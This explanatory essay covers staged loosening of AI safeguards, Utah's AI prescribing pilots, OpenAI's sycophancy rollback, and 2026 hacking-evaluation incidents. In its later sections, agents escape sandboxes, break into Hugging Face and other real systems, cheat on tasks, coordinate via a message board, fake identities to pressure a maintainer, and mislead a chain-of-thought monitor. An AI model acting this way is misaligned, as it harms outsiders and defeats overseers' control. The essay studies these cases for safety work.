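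A stopping rule also needs someone to watch for the harm. TikTok reviewed Chase Nasca's account more than a year after his death, and only because a journalist asked about him. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that Congress had raised concerns about harmful recommendations to young users in October 2021, before the experiment began. TikTok therefore knew which harm to look for, and could have counted each day how many users in each group were seeing long runs of videos about suicide, rather than waiting for a death.

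Chat services would find such monitoring harder, because much of the harm happens after the user closes the conversation. There is no well-known published trial in which a chatbot developer withheld a safeguard from randomly chosen live users and reported the effect on harm, although companies may have run such tests privately. Anthropic's published tests of its classifiers relied on attackers, recorded conversations and running the classifiers without letting them block anything. Withholding a weapons filter from live users would make little sense, because the harm is too rare to measure and too serious to risk. A filter that often blocks ordinary medical or legal questions would be a better candidate, because its mistakes are common enough to count in a short test on a few thousand consenting adults, and company staff could read the released answers the same day.

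## Loosening a safeguard in stages

An operator who doesn't want to leave anyone unprotected can weaken a safeguard a little, watch what happens, then decide whether to weaken it further. Utah's government and the developer Anthropic both did this in 2026. Moving in steps limits the damage from a bad decision. But unless some users keep the old setting, the operator can only compare one period with the next, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

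### Planning the steps

The operator first chooses the steps and their order. A filter's threshold can rise by a tenth at a time. Human oversight can go from approving every action to reviewing every action afterwards, and then to reviewing a sample. Reviewing every action afterwards still finds errors but no longer prevents them. Reviewers who see only a sample miss most errors unless somebody complains, so that step should come last. The operator should be able to undo each step and should avoid changing anything else, such as the model, at the same time.

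Before moving to the next stage, an operator should have enough evidence to put an upper bound on the true error rate. Suppose the operator will accept serious errors in at most 1 case in 200. By the rule of three, they need about 600 cases without a serious error, and more if any occur.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
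| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 2,100 |

The operator should choose the number of cases in advance, so that nobody can extend a stage until luck produces an acceptable result.

Returning to the previous stage should take less evidence than loosening the safeguard further, because an unnecessary return usually means a few weeks of inconvenience, while a late one leaves people exposed to harm. One serious injury might be enough to justify going back, and the operator can set a limit for milder errors beforehand. Someone also needs the authority to order the return, and the old setting has to be kept in working order.

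Each step must last long enough for the operator to collect the cases and detect any harm. Collecting 600 cases at 50 a day takes 12 days. If people can take 30 days to report a problem, the operator should wait another 30 days, or 42 in total, before the next step. A loosened filter may need even longer, because attackers have to discover the change before they can exploit it.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

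Let Y₁ be the harm in the period before a safeguard is loosened and Y₂ the harm in the period after. The change that the operator sees has two parts:

$$Y_2(\text{loose}) - Y_1(\text{strict}) = \bigl[Y_2(\text{loose}) - Y_2(\text{strict})\bigr] + \bigl[Y_2(\text{strict}) - Y_1(\text{strict})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of loosening, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. The operator can estimate Y₂(strict) by keeping a randomly chosen group on the strict setting. Without such a group, the operator has to assume that the second bracket is zero. That is rarely safe for an AI service, because new kinds of users arrive, the developer updates the model, and attackers share new techniques.

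The timing of the change can also distort the comparison. Companies tend to loosen safeguards after a quiet spell and tighten them after an incident. Since quiet spells and incidents are partly luck, harm will tend to rise after a loosening and fall after a tightening even if the safeguard has no effect.

An operator can partly fix this by loosening the safeguard for different groups at different times. In this invented example, a chat service loosens its filter in three countries, one month apart. The figures are harmful answers per million requests.

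| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 58 (loose) | 53 (loose) | 68 (loose) |
| Country B | 50 | 60 | 63 (loose) | 78 (loose) |
| Country C | 35 | 45 | 40 | 63 (loose) |

Harmful answers rose by 18 in country A when the service loosened the filter there. But they also rose by 10 in B and C, which still had the strict filter, so loosening accounts for only about 8 of the 18. The next month, they rose by just 3 in B after the change while falling by 5 in C, which again gives an effect of 8. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences:

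$$\text{effect} \approx (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Before-and-after comparisons within each country would have given estimates of 18, 3 and 23. In month 4, no country still has the strict filter, so the service can compare C only with A and B, where the filter is already loose. That comparison is valid only if the effect of loosening the filter in A and B has stopped changing.

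The method corrects for changes that affect every group equally, such as a new model. It doesn't correct for a scam that spreads in one country, or for attackers moving to wherever the filter is loosest. Choosing the order at random helps because it stops the operator from starting with the countries that seem safest. But three countries can go in only six orders, so even the most striking pattern would have a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. Six countries would give 720 orders.

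### Utah's prescribing pilots

Normally, only licensed clinicians can prescribe medicine. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that relaxes this safeguard for an app from Nolla Health, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The app examines a scan of the patient's face and their medical history, scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). Utah permits this by agreeing not to enforce certain rules against the company for a limited time (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

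| Stage | What the physician reviews | Highest error rate compatible with finding no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the pharmacy receives it | 3% |
| Next 400 patients | Every prescription, in weekly reviews afterwards | 0.6%, counting all 500 patients |
| Later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month | 3% for a sample of 100 |

The last column applies the rule of three, treating each patient as one case. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month in the final stage and reviewers found no errors in a sample of 100, as many as 30 of that month's prescriptions could still be wrong. Samples from several months would narrow the range, as long as the app stayed the same. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser gave a slightly different size for the second stage, about 500 patients,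 and said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can reveal common mistakes, but live patients may take worse photographs or leave things out of their medical history.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that pilots of this kind need at least 95 percent agreement with physicians before they can move to reviewing prescriptions afterwards. They also can't miss any hard stops, which are conditions that require the app to hand the case to a person. Nolla's hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. The office wants this record "across hundreds of cases", which the first 100 patients could supply only if many of them received several prescriptions.

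With 100 cases, a 95 percent threshold separates good systems from bad ones only roughly. If physicians disagreed with the app on 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. An app with a true rate of 7 percent would pass 29 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 4 percent would fail 21 percent of the time. If a company could repeat the stage after failing, the app with the 7 percent rate would have a 64 percent chance of passing within three attempts.

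Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Two good physicians may choose different creams for the same patient, and a physician and an app can make the same mistake. Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly addresses the first problem by asking companies to publish both how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. According to the state, two independent physicians check each prescription in the first stage, which provides the data for that comparison. But if they see the app's choice first, they may approve it too readily. It would be better for one of them to write a prescription before seeing the app's.

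The first stage can show what physician approval contributes while it is still in place. If physicians correct 3 of the first 100 prescriptions, experts can judge how much harm each error would have done. The second stage then shows how many errors reach patients without prior approval. To measure the difference directly, Utah could randomly choose which of the 400 patients have their prescriptions approved beforehand. With 200 patients in each group, the test would have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 10 percent rate of bad skin reactions from a 3 percent rate. It would be more likely to miss smaller differences, but no patient would be at greater risk than under the present plan.

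If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review. In the final stage, detecting such an event depends mostly on patients noticing and reporting a problem, since physicians may never see nine out of ten prescriptions. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients should help. Acne is a reasonable place to begin because the harm from a wrongly prescribed cream is usually mild and reversible.

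Utah's earlier pilots let AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In one of them, Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. A physician reviews each of its first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives it, and the Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the pharmacy receives them, and the requirement rises to more than 99 percent. These thresholds allow at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second, which is a stricter test than Nolla's and covers many more cases.

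Another company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 medications. Its original agreement let it leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per medication on average. Rarely prescribed drugs could have advanced almost untested because of a perfect record on common blood-pressure pills. The state changed the agreement so that each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is also a staggered change, so drugs still under full review could serve as a comparison for those that have advanced. However, the most commonly prescribed groups will tend to advance first, and they may differ in risk from the rest.

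About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. A clinician still had to authorise every request at that point, so the absence of incidents is little evidence of how the system would perform alone. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

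Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answered that a physician was still reviewing every refill and called each agreement "a controlled test". The tests are controlled in that the state supervises them, but the stages it describes don't include a control group. The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the direction of such pilots, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that physician review becomes occasional instead of continuous. This fairly describes the final stage, and whether the change matters depends on how well the sample and patients' reports detect errors.

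### How Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that it knew were too broad and intended to narrow later. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, so a false positive usually gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal. For a harmful request, the fallback prevents less harm than a refusal would, because it removes only the difference between what Fable 5 and the weaker model would have contributed.

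| 2026 | Change | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with almost all biology questions blocked and a wide safety margin in cybersecurity | Many more false positives than in earlier launches |
| June | Hidden limits on helping to build frontier language models become visible | Limits estimated to affect 0.03% of traffic, with more false positives possible |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked, with more false positives |
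| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

A safety margin is a range of requests that a filter blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter may reach only these requests and not the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative to very broad biology filters was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. When nobody knows where the dangerous requests begin, it is safer to start with a strict filter and loosen it later, because wrongly blocking a harmless request is easier to undo than helping someone make a weapon.

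The June change shows that a safeguard's visibility can affect how strict it has to be. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. An experimenter comparing two filters should therefore keep their visibility the same. Despite these advantages, Anthropic decided that hiding the safeguards had been the wrong choice, and Fortune (2026) reports that it apologised.

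Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter after researchers at Amazon got past it. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, blocking the technique in Fable 5 prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. The main benefit of the tighter filter was probably that Fable 5 became available again. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many.

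The 85 percent figure for biology comes from Anthropic's own testing and measures fallbacks, most of which had been false positives. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of allowed and blocked subjects and retrained the classifier. The company says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests and on professional research that could serve harmful ends, but it gives no figure for this in its announcement.

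Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much protection the change removed. Suppose the original classifier diverted 10,000 requests, including 20 harmful ones, and its replacement diverts 1,500 of them. If those 1,500 include all 20 harmful requests, users gain a great deal and lose no protection. If they include only 12, Fable 5 now answers the other 8. Fallbacks fall by 85 percent in both cases. Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth by testing both classifiers on the same set of attacks and publishing the share each one stops.

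Live traffic would be a poor check on the 85 percent figure. People who learned in June that Fable 5 wouldn't discuss biology may have stopped asking, then returned after the update, so the number of fallbacks could fall by much less than that. The weaker model also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. A fallback may therefore have hurt the user less in August than in June, and also prevented less harm.

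### Giving vetted users fewer safeguards

Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards under the name Claude Mythos 5. At launch, only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Vetting users replaces limits on what the model will do with limits on who can use it. This reduces the risk of deliberate misuse but offers little protection against a stolen account or harmful actions the model takes on its own.

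Comparing misuse of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would not isolate the effect of the safeguards that differ between them, because the models also have different users. Suppose Anthropic found 1 case of misuse per million requests among Mythos 5 users and 4 per million among Fable 5 users. The safeguards would appear to quadruple misuse, but the difference could arise because Anthropic chose trustworthy organisations to use Mythos 5. An automatic count of dangerous-looking answers would err in the other direction, making Mythos 5 seem far more harmful than it is, because security teams look for vulnerabilities and test exploits as part of their work.

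A fairer comparison would use only approved applicants. If Anthropic couldn't admit them all at once, it could admit them in random order and compare those who already had Mythos 5 with those still using Fable 5. This would show how much the additional safeguards slow legitimate defenders. It would show very little about the harm the safeguards prevent among the public, since approved applicants are least likely to cause it.

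### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally loosened a safeguard in ChatGPT when an update to GPT-4o made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each of which scores a different quality of an answer. The update included several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new signal probably also pushed the model towards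 sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A factorial test might have revealed that the changes interacted. OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, and most of its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Even a perfectly randomised test could not have solved the problem, because OpenAI was judging the model by much the same thing it had trained the model to produce. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well.

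The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and on Monday began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI could go back quickly because it still had the earlier model, but it lacked a useful middle step in its rollout. If it had stopped at 1 percent of users for a week, about 5 million people would have received the flattering model, and OpenAI would have had more time to read complaints and examine conversations. But a longer test would have helped only if someone had looked for sycophancy or been willing to stop the launch because of the testers' doubts.

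OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also proposed an early phase in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback. Volunteers may not be typical users, but their written comments could reveal a change in tone that wouldn't show up in a count of thumbs-ups.

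## Deciding whether a test without safeguards is too dangerous

Developers and government evaluators switch safeguards off in a laboratory to find out the most that a model could do without them, which loosening them step by step doesn't show. The model should have no way to harm the public from there, but in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models in such tests had acted against real people or organisations.

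### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

All three organisations were testing how well models can hack. In such a test, evaluators give an agent a practice target, such as a simulated company network, and tell it to break in. A classifier that blocks hacking would end the test at the first step, and the low score wouldn't measure what the model could do without the classifier. OpenAI (2026) said it left its usual classifiers off to estimate its models' maximum ability. Developers use such estimates to decide how strict a model's safeguards need to be.

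A classifier that blocks practice attacks also blocks real ones, so switching it off removes a protection for everyone outside the laboratory. The model's safety training helps less than usual, because the evaluators have told the model to break into something. Preventing real attacks then depends almost entirely on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

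### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. The cyber classifiers were off, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists other missing protections, including the system prompts and software that steer models in OpenAI's products, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought but did not run them on these tests.

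The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software only through a service that OpenAI ran internally. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet on July 8 and searched for the test's answers. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

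OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage in the software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again a day later. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

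The escape also spoiled the measurement, because most of the agents got correct answers by cheating and their scores therefore didn't measure hacking skill. A sandbox that agents can escape can make a test worthless as well as dangerous.

OpenAI later estimated what the missing safeguards would have contributed. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and software from its products reduced the rate at which models attacked systems outside the task, in some cases more than 100-fold. OpenAI also calculated that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this estimate may overstate how early the monitors would detect a new kind of incident.

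### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It checked 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude attacked the same company in four of the six, so Anthropic counted three incidents. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests.

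The models ran without Anthropic's usual classifiers and monitoring, though they kept their safety training. The test environments were meant to have no internet connection, and Claude was told in its prompts that they had none. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the environments.

In the four related runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning.

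The earliest of these runs dated from April, but nobody had noticed at Anthropic, Irregular or the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30. In August, while gathering records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Evaluators who report no incidents should therefore explain how thoroughly they have looked.

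Anthropic checked the recorded actions against its safeguards and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's training, but later concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

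### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download the tools they needed, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in total, using seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. A sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it did nothing to stop them from approaching strangers online.

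In 10 of the 122 runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Elsewhere, a member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

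On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the first unauthorised action had happened three days earlier. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

### What went wrong in more than one place

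Some agents went out of bounds when they could find no legitimate way to finish. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. At UK AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs implied that the task had no solution within the simulated network. One of Anthropic's models turned to the internet when it couldn't reach its intended target. But some agents at UK AISI had all the instructions they needed and still went out of bounds. Long runs also added to the danger. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning they did.

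The evaluators also had not stated the limits of the exercise. Anthropic did not specify in any of its prompts which systems Claude was allowed to attack. UK AISI did not tell agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. OpenAI's research prompts were more generic than its product prompts, which encourage models to stay within bounds.

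None of the three organisations had monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. OpenAI used its chain-of-thought monitors elsewhere, and UK AISI relied on general network security. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Finally, precautions that had been adequate for older models stayed in place for newer ones. A long record without incidents is weak evidence of safety if the models that produced it were less capable. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this quickly enough. It also had a warning from its own hacking tests. On July 21, a week before it discovered the incident, it reported cheating in all of them. The Decoder describes one case in which a model,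 given an unsolvable task by mistake, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April but says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

### How the risk grows with the number of runs

If each run has a chance p of causing an incident and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in n runs is

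$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this formula to UK AISI's rate, to an invented rate of 1 in 1,000, and to the rate in Anthropic's first search.

| Chance of an incident per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 122 (UK AISI) | 57% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 6 in 141,006 (Anthropic) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

At UK AISI's rate, 100 independent runs would almost certainly include an incident. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 10 percent, which is still high if an incident means breaking into a stranger's computer. Anthropic's rate is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from more than 141,000 runs. It also understates the danger of an open internet connection, because the total includes runs in which Claude may not have had one.

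An average over several models can misestimate the risk in the next test. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of UK AISI's runs and 9 of the 10 with unauthorised actions, a rate of 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 such run in 35, or 3 percent. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them. By the rule of three, zero in 44 is still compatible with a rate as high as about 7 percent, so that result wouldn't justify running those models 100 times with internet access.

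The formula also assumes that runs don't affect each other, but in these tests they sometimes did. At UK AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs are therefore not 10 separate discoveries, and an agent working alone might go out of bounds less often than the average suggests.

At OpenAI, the agents affected one another on a much larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study by METR and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they can't communicate, there is about a 10 percent chance that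 any get out, and usually only one will. If the first to get out tells the others and the same proportion join it as at OpenAI, the chance of an incident is still about 10 percent, but it will involve nearly 60 agents.

Runs also fail together when they share a fault. Suppose 8 percent of agents try to attack an outsider and a barrier stops 99 percent of attempts. If the barrier's failures are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through in 100 runs is about 8 percent. But if the barrier depends on a network setting that somebody may forget to change, it will stop every attempt in some tests and none in others. Evaluators can limit both problems by giving each run its own storage and credentials, erasing everything between runs, and starting with a small batch that they read in full before continuing.

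### Deciding whether to go ahead

Before planning a test without safeguards, evaluators should ask whether its result could change a decision. Another high score adds little if the developer already knows that the model is dangerous enough to need its strictest filters. The test may be worth considerable effort, however, if the developer will use the score to decide whether to release the model's weights.

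Evaluators should then list everything that would protect outsiders if an agent tried to attack them, and record who last checked each item. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. Neither it nor Irregular knew that this layer was faulty. UK AISI's list would have included no technical barrier between the agents and the public. The test isn't ready if the failure of one item would let an agent reach an outsider's computer. The list shouldn't include outsiders' own caution, because evaluators can't check it and have no right to depend on it.

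The next step is to test the containment separately from the model's hacking skill. Anthropic now asks outside partners to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. They also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. These tests run offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. In March 2026, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for the same purpose.

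Passing such a test is limited evidence that a sandbox will hold. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents found unknown flaws in the software service. If a model fails to escape in 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be 3 percent, and the real evaluation may give it thousands of attempts or much more time. Evaluators should test the sandbox with the model they plan to evaluate, because a sandbox that contained an older model may not contain a newer one.

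Evaluators also need to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution, preferably by having a person or program complete it in the environment the agent will use. This can conflict with the purpose of the test, since measuring a model's maximum ability requires tasks that earlier models couldn't solve. If nobody can confirm that a solution exists, the evaluators should strengthen the containment and make it easy for an agent to stop. OpenAI now trains models by rewarding them for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely.

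The prompt should state which systems, actions and connections the agent may use. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the description is false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instruction would still apply, although an agent can disobey it.

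During the test, a monitor should read the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic and compare them with the stated limits. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspected escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies mainly on it. In Anthropic's retrospective tests, one monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The live blocking monitors caught the incident reliably.

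Someone also has to act on the alerts, as the June 27 alert showed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A stopping rule should specify which events end the test, such as any unexpected internet access, and who can order the stop. It should stop all the runs, because other agents may already have learned the same method. Restarting also needs a rule. OpenAI resumed testing in July after closing the route it knew about, although its security leaders still did not understand the message board. A better rule would have required them to explain, before any new run began, how the agents had got out and what they had shared.

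### Safer tests that may answer the question

Many questions about a safeguard don't require an unprotected model with real tools. The table lists some alternatives and the main gap in each.

| Question | Safer test | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Would a filter have caught these actions? | Run saved transcripts through the filter | How the agent would respond to a block |
| How well can the model hack? | Remove the hacking classifier but keep monitors and network limits | What it could do with unrestricted access |
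| Do the task and emergency stop work? | Try them with a weaker model | Whether they work with a stronger one |
| Would the model attack outsiders? | Simulate the response to every action | Whether it would behave the same way with real targets |

The first method is replay, which OpenAI and Anthropic used to estimate what their missing safeguards would have done. It requires a recording of the behaviour.

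Partial removal is useful because only some safeguards interfere with a measurement. To run ExploitGym, OpenAI had to switch off classifiers that block hacking, but it didn't have to leave its chain-of-thought monitors off. A monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't lower an agent's score unless somebody stops the run. System prompts are a harder case. OpenAI reports that its production prompt and software made agents far less likely to attack outside systems, but not whether they also lowered the agents' scores on legitimate tasks. Evaluators could measure any such drop on a few tasks in a disconnected network before deciding to leave the prompt out.

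Anthropic used simulation to study the removal of a safeguard, which would have been reckless to test with real tools. The company screens its training tasks for ones that reward cheating. To find out what could happen without this screening, its researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks and placed it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model wrote the result of every action, so the agent never touched a real system. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

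### Whether such tests should continue

The case for continuing these tests is that developers can't choose sensible safeguards for a model whose abilities they don't know. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If evaluators stopped, defenders might first learn of those abilities from an attack. UK AISI argues that its purpose is to uncover behaviour like this before developers release more capable systems.

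The case against testing without safeguards is that the tests now endanger people who gain little from them directly and don't know they are happening. Users in a holdout have at least accepted a company's terms of service, but Hugging Face and the maintainer approached by Mythos 5 had no say. Hacking tests are also unusually risky because, as Anthropic points out, they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Public authorities have started to take an interest too. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

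Much of this disagreement is about whether a sandbox can contain a model that is being tested for its ability to find new flaws. Evaluators can't be sure beforehand, because they don't yet know how good the model is. Disconnecting the network removes most of the danger to outsiders but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. The summer's incidents are therefore a strong argument against testing unprotected models with an open connection, but a much weaker one against testing them offline. An evaluator who thinks internet access is essential should have to show why copies of the necessary tools inside the sandbox wouldn't be enough.

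The three organisations chose to continue with tighter controls. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, began moving risky work into more strongly isolated sandboxes and restricted their network access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. Anthropic paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest to stronger sandboxes and resumed them by the end of August. Its partners must now follow the practices described above if they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. UK AISI said that evaluators would no longer have internet access by default and would have to justify it each time. It also said it was adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended.

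By December 2026, UK AISI was again testing models without their cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the part they were told to reach in all 23 completed runs. Without a planted route, the institute could not have confirmed beforehand that the task had a solution, which made containment more important. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying that the internet was off throughout. A Romanian news report, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, says the institute also monitored the models separately to keep them within the test.

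However, a misconfigured router gave the models more access to the simulated network at the start than the institute had intended. This made the task easier and the result harder to interpret, but because the internet was off, the error didn't let the models reach anyone outside.

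## Judging whether the result holds in ordinary use

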